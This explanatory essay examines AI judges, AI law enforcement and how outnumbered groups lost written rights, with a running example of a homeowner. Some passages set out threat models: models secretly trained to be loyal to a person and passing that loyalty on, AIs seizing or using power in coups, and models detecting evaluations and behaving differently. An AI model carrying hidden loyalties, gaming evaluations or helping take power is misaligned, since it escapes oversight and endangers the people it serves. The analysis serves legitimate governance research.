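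Caputo suggests using a model trained on publicly agreed principles to check whether a judge's ruling follows plausibly from precedent. Caputo thinks the obvious last stage would be for the model to decide the cases, though there might be humanistic reasons to keep human judges.

### A war crimes appeal decided by judges and by AI

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave a language model a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already put to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the appeal varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Neither the defendant's character nor the public's opinion of him should have affected the legal question.

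Sympathy influenced the human judges, who followed precedent less closely. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

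The 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, so only about eight saw each one and the human results are rough. Posner and Saran nevertheless think the judges did better, because judges who can depart from a rule can avoid a bad outcome. Part of their argument, as Norton and Rapoport recount it in the *ABI Journal*, is that GPT-4o decided like a student, and students are presumably worse judges than professionals. This is inconclusive, because students may be worse at many parts of the job and still be less likely to rule against someone they dislike.

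Human judges also apply rules they think are wrong. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says that if the law compels a bad result she will hold her nose "and do it". But she may warn the lawyers beforehand that they should settle, or add a footnote urging the appeals court to reconsider its approach. If the retired owner lost in her courtroom, such a footnote might help on appeal.

### Newer models

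In February 2026, Posner and Saran published a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

A much larger comparison suggests that the models' strictness depends on their instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Humans balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice.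 Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision, made them only somewhat less rigid.

An official who chose the court's instructions could decide whether the owner had legal rights in practice, without changing the statutes or the Constitution. She would want those instructions to be public and as hard to change as the rules of court.

The newest models seem to strike a better balance. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries for *JusticeAxis*. For each, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. The team's October results cover 128 of the cases. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was closest to the court's judgment in 120 of them, and to the rigid judgment in seven of the other eight. Smaller models with downloadable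 weights did worse and tended to err towards the unsupported judgment. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, was closest to it in 45 per cent of cases.

Tu and colleagues gave the models the relevant statutes and comparable precedents, which made the task easier because the models didn't have to find them. Still, the results weaken the claim in *Judge AI* that a model cannot weigh circumstances. They also cast doubt on part of Paar's (2026) argument that AI lacks every core capability of a judge, including the legal skill to assess established facts.

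Paar's concern about finding the facts is stronger. Tu and colleagues tested a smaller model with their own supporting software, and its average score fell by 24 points when they replaced the audio recordings with written descriptions. A court that decided the owner's case from documents alone might miss something important in how a witness answered.

### When every judge gives the same answer

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Consistency is usually good, because a litigant's result should not depend on which judge hears the case.

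But disagreement among judges also gives an unpopular argument a chance. Suppose 30 per cent of human judges would accept that the levy amounts to a taking, and ten owners in different places sue separately. The chance that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Other lawyers can cite that ruling, and a higher court may eventually adopt it. If copies of one AI hear all ten cases and that AI consistently rejects the argument, nobody wins. An appeal to another copy would probably fail too.

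Kolt calls this kind of uniformity a "legal monoculture". Courts could reduce it by assigning cases at random to models from several developers. Some of the unfairness of relying on luck would return, but most litigants in the owner's position would probably prefer random assignment.

### Who argues for the owner

The owner's chances would also depend on who wrote her arguments. Suttle and Lillis (*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, 2026) took 15 appeals from the US, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI advocates wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and models in 20 configurations acted as judges. Because each advocate argued both sides of the cases, one that won much more than half the time must have won because of its arguments rather than the merits.

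The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge, and roughly 66 to 73 per cent of the time when the judge was GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro. If the owner relied on a free, outdated model and the data centre company used the best one available, she would probably lose a case that either side could have won.

Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, who also respond to better lawyers, so their results are not evidence that AI judges are worse. A court could also fix much of the problem cheaply by offering both sides the same AI advocate. Schneier points out that rich litigants will still have an advantage if a human working with an AI argues better than an AI alone, because they will have both and poor litigants will have only the AI.

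### Where AI decides disputes now

In public courts, AI mostly assists human judges. Surveys suggest that a majority of US federal judges use it in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. In February, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026).

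Datzov (2024) writes in *AI Jurisprudence* that numerous courts around the world have adopted their first automated adjudicators. Some of the famous examples are overstated. Press reports in 2019 described an Estonian "robot judge" for small claims, but Estonia's justice ministry later said it was not developing one. China's courts use AI extensively, but 2022 guidance from the country's highest court bars AI from deciding a case in place of a judge.

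Private arbitration has gone further, because the parties to a contract can largely choose who settles their disputes. In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner describes the work of Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association. In November 2025 the association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. The AI assesses the claims and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) promotes automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap.

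American courts can set aside an arbitration award for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not because the arbitrator misread the law. The human reviewer may therefore be the last person who can correct the AI's mistake. If the retired owner's mortgage contract required arbitration, she might have given up her right to go to court without realising it.

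Schneier suggests letting AIs make the first decision and humans hear the appeals. This would work only with enough human judges. Suppose AIs decide 10 million disputes a year, the losers appeal 1 per cent of them, and a human judge can hear 200 appeals a year. The country would need 500 appeal judges. If AI lawyers made appealing almost free and the rate rose to 20 per cent, the country would need 10,000 judges, more than ten times the number of life-tenured judgeships in the US federal courts. Officials would be tempted to let AIs screen the appeals, and many people would never have their appeal heard by a human.

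European law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions that have legal effects, often including a right to human intervention. But an ordinary statute can authorise exceptions if it contains suitable safeguards, so a legislature could narrow this right too.

### A strict judge and a hostile statute

If the law still protected the retired owner, she might well prefer an AI judge. Many American states elect their judges, and an elected judge who ruled for an unpopular group could lose the next election. A judge like GPT-4o in the war crimes experiment would award her compensation even if voters resented it. She might also fare better against a famous company. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige swayed language models less than it swayed people, although a victim's apparent virtue swayed the models more.

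The same judge would enforce the levy, the narrow definition and the 72-hour deadline just as strictly. Telling it to do justice instead would be risky, because the models Katz and Zamir tested disregarded legal rules when told to do so, presumably including any that protected the owner. Strict AI judges are therefore only as safe for humans as whoever writes the statutes. They could be an improvement while humans control the legislature, but if AIs controlled it, the owner would need judges willing to strike laws down.

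Posner would have humans decide close cases, where the law could support either side. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he compared such a case to a coin toss and said a person should toss the coin so that others could dispute the result. He also doubts that the reasons an AI gives for a decision are the ones that produced it. This doubt matters most if the AI has something to gain from the decision.

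None of these experiments gave the AI judge such a stake. GPT-4o had no more reason to favour one side of a war crimes appeal than a human judge did. In a dispute over whether to demolish a woman's house for a data centre, an AI judge might care about the computing power or the interests of other AIs. Language models tend to rate their own writing above people's, but that is weak evidence of how they would treat AIs in court.

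Researchers could test this by adapting the design of *Judge AI*. They could give models a dispute over a forced sale in which the displaced owner is a human in half the versions and an AI-run company in the rest. They could also vary whether precedent favours the owner. A model that followed precedent only when it helped the AI-run company would be biased. Passing the test would be less informative than failing it because, as Kolt notes, models often detect evaluations and may behave differently during them.

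Human judges normally step aside when they have a stake in a case, but they cannot when every judge has the same stake. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges had sued over their own pay. The Supreme Court heard the case because every federal judge had an interest in the outcome, and it ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute and against them on the other two. If AIs replaced all human judges, every dispute between humans and AIs would raise the same problem.

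Mixed courts are one possible answer. From the fourteenth century until 1870, a foreigner on trial in England could often ask for a jury that was half foreign. Similarly, a panel of equal numbers of humans and AIs could hear the owner's case, but its designers would have to decide in advance who would win if the panel split evenly.

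## What changes when AIs enforce the law?

Suppose a mixed panel rules for the retired owner. Police officers must still keep the demolition crew off her land, and the government could order them not to. Governments usually obey such rulings, even though courts have no police or army of their own. Most of the explanations political scientists have offered depend on the government needing help from people who could refuse.

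### Why rulers obey constitutions

Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In its model, a ruler can survive with the support of either of two groups but falls if both withdraw it, so the ruler tries to rob one group while the other stands aside.

Suppose the groups are retirees and workers, and the ruler wants to take 3 from the retirees. Resisting costs a group 1, whether or not it succeeds. These illustrative payoffs give the game the structure Weingast describes:

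| What happens | Ruler | Retirees | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler respects the pension | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| The ruler takes 3 and nobody resists | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| The ruler takes 3 and only retirees resist | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| The ruler takes 3 and only workers resist | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| The ruler takes 3 and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If this happens only once, the workers do better by standing aside and the retirees gain nothing by resisting alone, so the ruler takes the money.

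The result can change if the ruler gets the same chance every year and the workers might be the next target. Suppose the retirees will defend the workers only if the workers defend them now. By standing aside, the workers save 1 this year but lose 3 in every later year. Resisting is better for them unless they value each year at less than a quarter of the one before. A ruler who expects both groups to resist leaves the pension alone, because attacking it would yield 0 instead of 2.

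Both groups must also agree on what counts as robbery, and a written constitution can help by defining it publicly. Weingast (2005) adds in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises, such as England's Glorious Revolution.

Now suppose AIs do the work and run the weapons, so that they can bring down the ruler without help. They will not need the retirees next year, so they have no reason to give up 1 to save the pension. The ruler can rob the retirees every year as long as he leaves the AIs alone. If the AIs were split into rival blocs and no bloc could win alone, humans might still be worth having as allies, but only if they had something to contribute.

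Rulers are especially tempted to cheat people who have already helped them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, calls the temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters a central problem in politics. The retired owner is in this position because she has paid her taxes and cannot take them back. Myerson argues that a leader keeps his promises when his active supporters can judge him together. If those supporters were the AIs that carried out his orders, she would not be among those judging him.

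*Guarding the Guardians* offers her slightly more hope. It argues that rulers can credibly protect rights only by sharing power, because more people, whoever they are, will then defend the status quo. Its model also implies that rulers share more power when new technology raises the returns on investment. An AI boom could therefore strengthen property law in general, and with it her title to the house. It would do less to protect her pension, because investors don't depend on it.

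### Levinson on paper commitments

In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the law professor Daryl Levinson asks why powerful people ever accept constitutional limits. James Madison, one of the US Constitution's main designers, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a majority. Levinson describes several reasons why these limits can still hold, and most of them would be weaker if AIs held the power.

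A constitution spares people from fighting over who is in charge, so even the losers usually prefer it to a civil war. It works best when people mainly need a settled answer, such as the date a president's term ends. When the stakes are high, politicians tend to find a way around constitutional limits, and AIs might do the same to get land they badly wanted. Old rules also last because it is hard to get everyone to agree on new ones, but millions of copies of an AI that think alike might agree quickly.

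Political rivals also avoid violating each other's rights when they expect to take turns in power. Democrats in power may leave Republican speech alone so that Republicans will do the same for them later. AIs that never expected to lose an election would have no such reason to treat humans well.

Existing laws and institutions also gain support over time. Parties and lawyers adapt to them and would lose by changing them. AIs could learn new procedures much faster, so they might lose less, although an AI-run company with long contracts would still have an interest in stable law. Programmes like Social Security also build their own support, because the people who receive benefits vote to keep them. But Levinson points out that laws admitting more immigrants can reinforce themselves in the same way, as the newcomers gain political power and use it to help those who come after them. A law that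 gave AIs the vote could reinforce itself much faster.

Levinson also expects that as constitutions age, they will become less connected to the interests that first supported them. People wrote today's constitutions when every worker, taxpayer and soldier was human.

### A state that does not need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January of that year, argue that states serve people partly because they depend on them. They think AI could end this dependence without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument about the state relies on several claims:

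1. AIs will do most of the work that people do now.
2. States will then live mainly on taxes from AI production, and will pay less attention to citizens whose taxes they do not need.
3. AIs will replace officials, who can now use their discretion to soften a harsh rule.
4. AIs will replace soldiers and police officers, who can now refuse orders or let a government fall.
5. AI surveillance will allow governments to stop protests before they grow.
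6. Competition will push governments to make these changes even if their citizens would be safer without them.

Any of these could turn out to be false. The first has a little support in recent figures. In 2026, employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of American gross domestic income.

Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US GDP stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, but that figure is not comparable with the lower one, which leaves out what the self-employed earn from their work. On the narrower measure, the share had already fallen from about 58 per cent in 1970 to about 52 per cent in the early 2010s, before companies were selling language models. AI can therefore explain only a small part of the decline. The decline also does not show that the state can manage without people, since workers still receive about half of the country's income and humans own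 the companies that receive most of the profits.

The US government still depends heavily on people for revenue. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of federal revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states" to show what might happen if that changed. These states are funded by sources such as oil, so they have less need to listen to their citizens.

Kuwait fits this description fairly well. Its citizens receive generous benefits, but the emir suspended parliament in 2024, and the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship. Norway does not fit, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian.

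Norway suggests that well-established rights can survive after a state gains oil money as well as taxes. But Norway still needs its people to staff its ministries, police and army. No oil state has been able to do without people entirely, so even the worst of them are an imperfect guide to what would happen if AIs enforced the law.

The claim about officials depends on what legislators allow, since they could keep humans in charge of decisions such as whether to seize a house for unpaid tax. A human clerk might overlook the owner's missed deadline, but might also be lazy, corrupt or prejudiced against her. Kulveit and colleagues accept that an automated state could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. The owner might be better off in such a state for years, and have little reason to object until she needed an official to disobey.

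A right can outlast the need that helped people win it, especially when those who hold it can vote against losing it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed their populations' labour, taxes and military service. Yet when the US ended conscription in 1973, it did not take the vote away from anyone.

Competition may force governments to automate their armies, since a country with slower weapons could lose a war. The pressure to automate the local police is much weaker, because slower policing would not make a country more likely to be invaded. Governments could therefore keep human police for a long time if they wanted to, but they would also need to prevent the automated army from being used against citizens.

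### Moscow, August 1991

Soviet hardliners tried to take power on 19 August 1991 and discovered how much a government depends on its forces. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, stayed in its parliament building while tens of thousands of people gathered outside.

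The plotters planned to use Alpha, a special forces unit of the KGB, to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August. Alpha's officers saw that many people would die and told their superiors they would not take part. Some army commanders held back too. Three protesters died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but nobody stormed the building, and the coup collapsed the next day. Accounts differ on whether the plotters ever gave a final order, and the officers had reason to exaggerate their defiance afterwards.

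They also had selfish reasons to refuse. Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius that January. Civilians died, and Gorbachev denied giving the order, so an officer in Moscow could easily imagine taking the blame again.

Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) argue in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* that officials have less to gain by complying with a government's unlawful acts if they expect a law-abiding government to return, because they expect it not to enforce those acts.

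Refusing an order does not always stop it from being carried out. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, a court sent him to prison, and his troops went in under other officers.

A robot has no career to protect and no relatives in the crowd, so whether it refuses an order depends on how its developers trained it and who can change its instructions. Robots that run the same model are also likely to make the same decision. Suppose a plot needs 200 officers, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the rest. The chance that all obey is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. If the officers are instead 200 copies of one model that all make the same decision, with a 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all obey is 98 per cent. Human officers influence one another, so the real difference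 would be smaller, but the copies would still be more likely to all obey.

If the model were reliable, copying it would help the owner, because two hundred robots that always refused unlawful orders would protect her better than Alpha's officers could. This is one of the hopes behind law-following AIs, which their developers would design to refuse such orders even from a president.

Without that reliability, the people who control the machines replace soldiers as the check on a ruler. Bostrom and Shulman therefore propose that governments build autonomous security forces only under the joint supervision of several groups. A robot unit might, for example, need digital keys from the government, the opposition and a court before it could act against civilians. Such a rule could slow the response to a riot, and it would fail if the key-holders colluded or if one of them could secretly build a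 second force. It would at least prevent a president acting alone from ordering the robots to clear the owner's street.

### Coups by a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or warn others, but AIs could take their place.

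Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model could pass on this loyalty to the models it helps build, including those the army buys. Or a small group could keep the best AIs to itself and use them to plan the coup, hack opponents and design new weapons.

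In all three cases the threat comes from a few humans, and it does not depend on the AIs having goals of their own. Laws that denied AIs property, personhood and votes would therefore not prevent it. A human president could still use obedient AIs to take the owner's house.

This makes it hard to say how obedient an AI should be. People who fear that AIs will have bad goals want them to accept orders and let humans switch them off, while people who fear coups want them to refuse some orders. A security AI could address both fears if it refused to attack a parliament but did not resist being switched off. Who can retrain the AI matters as much as who can command it, because a plotter who was allowed to retrain it could remove the refusal.

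Davidson and his co-authors propose that independent experts audit models for secret loyalties, and that several groups share access to the most powerful capabilities so that no faction could use them alone. An opposition party or a court with comparable AIs might detect a plot in time. These protections have to be in place early. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination technology could make despots harder to overthrow and reduce their need to accommodate the elite or the public.

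### Perfect enforcement

Police forces miss most minor offences, and some serious ones, because they have too few people. Kolt warns that AIs could allow "perfect enforcement", in which officials or their machines detect and penalise nearly every breach of the law.

Much of AI enforcement would be good for someone whose rights the state still respects. Suppose the data centre beside the owner's house saves $10,000 each time it runs its cooling fans illegally at night, and the fine is $50,000. If inspectors catch one breach in 20, the expected fine is $2,500, so the company runs the fans. An AI that catches 99 in 100 would raise the expected fine to $49,500, and the company would turn them off. The owner would not have to hire a lawyer or stay up recording the noise. The same system could also notice a missing pension payment before she did.

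It would also detect her offences. If she commits three trivial offences a week, such as putting her bins out early, and each carries a 40-dollar fine, a 1 per cent chance of detection costs her about 62 dollars a year. Perfect detection would cost her 6,240 dollars, or 26 per cent of her 24,000-dollar pension. Legislators probably set the fine on the assumption that officials would miss most offences, so they would have to reduce many penalties to keep the law as lenient as it is now.

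If AIs enforced every law strictly, voters might insist on repealing the bad ones. In his 1869 inaugural address, US President Ulysses Grant said that strict enforcement was the most effective way to get bad laws repealed. This is plausible when the people paying the fines can vote out the legislators. If humans were a small minority of voters, strict enforcement could make them miserable without changing the law.

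Kolt mainly worries that perfect enforcement would prevent people from resisting unjust laws. For example, AIs could police online conversations and penalise people before they had a chance to challenge a law in court. But people often can't challenge a law in court unless the state enforces it at least sometimes. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the US Supreme Court refused to decide whether Connecticut could ban married couples from using contraceptives, because the state almost never prosecuted anyone for using them.

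Later that year, Estelle Griswold and the doctor Lee Buxton opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, hoping the police would arrest them. The police did, and a court fined them $100 each. They appealed, and in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down the ban.

Griswold wanted the police to catch her, so perfect detection would not have stopped this case. Software might have stopped it by refusing to let the clinic order supplies or make appointments, because nobody could then have broken the law and there would have been no conviction to appeal. Legislators could preserve test cases by allowing people to challenge a law before breaking it. American courts already permit this when someone faces a credible threat of prosecution, and an AI that caught every violator would make that threat very credible.

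Mass protest would be harder to preserve. In May 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested so many Black schoolchildren for marching against segregation that the jails ran out of room. Photographs of police dogs and fire hoses turned much of the country against the city's officials. If an AI had instead cancelled the marchers' bus tickets and deducted a fine from their parents' bank accounts, it would not have needed jails, and photographers would have had little to record.

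Enforcement may also be perfect only when the people in charge want it to be. As Kolt notes, companies could tell their AIs not to enforce certain laws when that suited their business. If the firm that supplied the city's enforcement AI also owned the data centre, the AI might fine a woman for her bins every week but ignore the noise rules the firm broke by running the data centre's fans all night.

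### Courts without police

Giving human judges the last word might not be enough to protect people's rights from AI police. Levinson argues that courts cannot by themselves explain why governments obey constitutions. He quotes the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who asks why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

In 1788 Madison predicted that if a rebellion alarmed people enough to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". In May 1861, during the Civil War, the army imprisoned John Merryman at Fort McHenry in Baltimore. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general in charge to bring him to court. The general refused, and the marshal Taney sent to summon him for contempt could not get past the gate. Taney wrote an opinion saying that President Lincoln had exceeded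 his powers, but Merryman stayed in the fort for several more weeks.

In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school that a federal court had ordered to desegregate. The students got in because President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers and took command of the Guard. The court had the same legal authority before the soldiers arrived, but enforcing its order depended on a president who was willing to use them.

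Technology could make some judgments easier to enforce. A land registry could require a court's digital key before it transferred a disputed title, so that no official could quietly put the owner's house in someone else's name. But this would not stop anyone from bulldozing the house. A court order to pay the owner's pension would also fail if the treasury's AIs refused to send the money and nobody could make them.

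Judges could have their own robots to enforce their orders. Even the US Marshals, who protect federal courts and carry out their orders, belong to the Justice Department. A separate force would make judges less dependent on the president, but it would have to be strong enough to resist the government's robots, and citizens would then need protection from the judges who controlled it.

Politicians have often tolerated independent courts because they expected to lose power one day and wanted protection when they did. An AI government that did not expect to lose power would have less reason to obey a human judge. A homeowner whose house the government wanted to demolish might therefore be safer with AI judges and human police than with human judges and AI police, but only if the police could stop the demolition machines.

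## How have groups fared that kept legal rights after losing power?

If AIs ran the legislature, the courts and the police, people would be relying on rights they wrote down while they were still in charge. Some human groups in that position kept their rights for a century, while others lost nearly everything they had been promised in writing, even though the document stayed in force. Historians write more about broken promises than kept ones, so these cases are not a random sample, but they show what a new majority tends to do when it wants something that legally belongs to someone else.

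### Black voters in Louisiana

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, bars states from denying citizens the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude". During Reconstruction, when federal troops supervised the defeated South, Black men in Louisiana voted in large numbers and won office. In 1877 the president withdrew the troops protecting the state's Republican government, and white Democrats took over. Fraud and violence reduced Black voters' influence, but about 130,000 were still registered two decades later.

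In 1898 a Louisiana convention wrote a new state constitution whose voting rules did not mention race. To register, a man had to pass a literacy test or own taxable property worth at least 300 dollars, a large amount at the time according to 64 Parishes, an encyclopedia of Louisiana. Many poor white men would have met neither requirement, so the delegates exempted anyone whose father or grandfather could vote in 1867, when former slaves could not. The clause, reprinted in BlackPast's *(1898) Louisiana Grandfather Clause* (2010), gave men until September 1898 to claim the exemption. Only 111 Black men registered under the clause, by declaring that their fathers were white voters.

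The number of registered Black voters fell to 5,000 by 1900 and to 1,000 by 1904, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity. Federal law stopped Louisiana from excluding Black jurors, so the convention's delegates let nine of twelve jurors convict in serious cases, which meant that one or two Black jurors could no longer affect the verdict. Humans on a mixed panel of human and AI judges could lose their influence in the same way.

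The courts offered no help for decades. Jackson Giles voted in Montgomery, Alabama, from 1871 to 1901, when that state adopted a similar constitution and officials refused to register him. Dickinson College's *Giles v. Harris (1903)* (2010) recounts that he sued on behalf of himself and 5,000 other Black residents. The US Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the registration scheme was a fraud, as Giles said, the Court could not cure it by adding him to the fraudulent list. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Giles v. Harris, 1903* quotes Holmes as writing that unless the Court was prepared to supervise the voting itself, an order would give Giles only "an empty form".

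The Supreme Court struck down grandfather clauses in 1915. In 1921 Louisiana adopted a different test, which required applicants to interpret a section of the state or federal constitution. The registrar chose the section and decided whether the answer was good enough. *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) found that Black registration dropped by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes that used this test, with little effect on white registration. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana struck down the test in *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), relying mainly on the Fifteenth Amendment. In 1965, 67 years after Louisiana adopted its grandfather clause, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act and sent federal officials to register voters.

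The amendment still had some value in 1963, because judges could apply a right that already existed. But it protected almost nobody in Louisiana until people outside the state were willing to enforce it.

### Treaties with Native American nations

In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not given up. Georgia wanted that land, particularly after prospectors found gold on it, and extended its own laws over the Cherokee. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the state went on giving that land away by lottery. Three years later, a small group of Cherokee without authority from their government signed a treaty that exchanged the tribe's eastern land for $5 million and territory in the west. The Senate ratified it with one vote to spare. In 1838 soldiers began forcing some 16,000 Cherokee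 to leave, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of them died.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that removing the Cherokee was a mistake that harmed even the United States. Earlier presidents had planned to acquire the land gradually as the Cherokee took up modern farming, and breaking the promises made to them gave other tribes a reason to distrust American offers, which worsened later wars. This may well be true, but the government removed them anyway.

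The Kiowa, Comanche and Plains Apache had better-drafted protection. Under their 1867 treaty, no sale of reservation land was valid unless three-quarters of their adult men signed it. A rule that only the protected group can give up its rights is close to the strongest constitutional design available to an outnumbered humanity. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale. The Kiowa said that interpreters had misled them, and the Interior Department later reported that too few men had signed. Congress approved the sale by statute in 1900 anyway, paying $2 million for about 2 million acres.

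Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the interior secretary to stop the sale of tribal land. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override an Indian treaty with an ordinary law. The justices said they had to presume that Congress had acted in good faith, and called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property. They did not decide whether enough men had signed the agreement to sell, because they held that Congress did not need the tribes' consent.

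Later courts have revived some of these promises. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Creek reservation still existed for purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never clearly abolished it. By then Oklahoma had governed the area as its own for more than a century.

### White Zimbabweans after 1980

White Zimbabweans negotiated their protections while they still had an army. They made up about 3 per cent of the population, and some 6,000 white farmers held around 40 per cent of the land, including most of the best land. The constitution agreed at Lancaster House in London in 1979 reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for whites. It allowed the government to take farmland only for limited purposes and required it to pay adequate compensation promptly, in foreign currency if the owner wanted it.

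These rules had expiry dates. Removing the reserved seats required a unanimous vote of the lower house for seven years, and changing the land clause required one for ten, so one white member could block either change. Parliament abolished the seats in 1987, soon after the seven years ended. In December 1990, months after the ten years ended, it replaced "adequate" compensation with "fair" compensation and barred courts from ruling on whether a payment was fair.

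Even then the government took relatively little land by force for another decade. White-owned farms earned much of the country's foreign currency, and foreign donors were watching. In February 2000 voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take farms without paying for the land. Veterans of the independence war and others began occupying white-owned farms, and in April Parliament amended the existing constitution to add a similar land clause.

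When Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled that the seizures of white-owned farms were unlawful, the government told the chief justice, Anthony Gubbay, that it could not guarantee his safety. He left in 2001, and a court with new members approved the seizures. A 2005 amendment transferred the listed farms to the state and stopped owners from challenging the seizures in court. Some farmers won at a regional tribunal in 2008, but Zimbabwe ignored the ruling and the region's governments suspended the tribunal. Of about 4,500 white commercial farmers in 2000, only a few hundred stayed on their land. In 2020 the government agreed to pay $3.5 billion for their buildings and other improvements, but by 2025 it had paid only a small part.

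The entrenched clauses protected the farmers for as long as they lasted. The farmers seem to have stayed safe for a second decade because they were economically useful, which retired humans would not be.

### White South Africans and the property clause

White South Africans lost their monopoly on political power in 1994. Section 25 of the 1996 constitution requires "just and equitable" compensation for expropriated property, which can be less than the market price. Judges weigh the market value against factors such as how the owner acquired the property. Amending the clause requires a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces.

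A South African government audit in 2017 found that white people, who are less than a tenth of the population, owned 72 per cent of the farmland held by individuals. The governing African National Congress (ANC) proposed a constitutional amendment stating that compensation for expropriated land could be nil. In December 2021 the amendment won 204 votes to 145, but it needed a two-thirds majority of 267. The Economic Freedom Fighters, a party to the ANC's left, voted against it because they wanted the state to take custody of all land. The two parties together held 274 seats, so the two-thirds rule protected white landowners only because the parties disagreed about how far to weaken the constitution's property clause.

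In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an Expropriation Act, which had needed only an ordinary majority to pass. It allows the state to take land without compensation where that would be just and equitable, for example when an owner has abandoned the land or holds it only to profit from a rise in its price. Courts can still review each case, and an owner living on her land is at much less risk of losing it without compensation than a speculator is. Still, the Act gave supporters of the failed amendment part of what they wanted.

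### Princes, peers and Finland's Swedish speakers

European aristocrats often did better. After the revolution of 1918, Germany abolished the privileges of its royal and noble families but left most of their property alone. In 1926 left-wing parties forced a referendum on expropriating the former ruling families without compensation. About 14.5 million people voted in favour and fewer than 1 million against, but the measure needed the support of half of all eligible voters, or about 20 million, so opponents defeated it by not voting. In 1945 authorities in the Soviet zone seized estates of more than 100 hectares without compensation, and a referendum rule could not have stopped them. Russian landowners had fared even worse, as the Bolsheviks abolished their property by decree the day after taking power in 1917.

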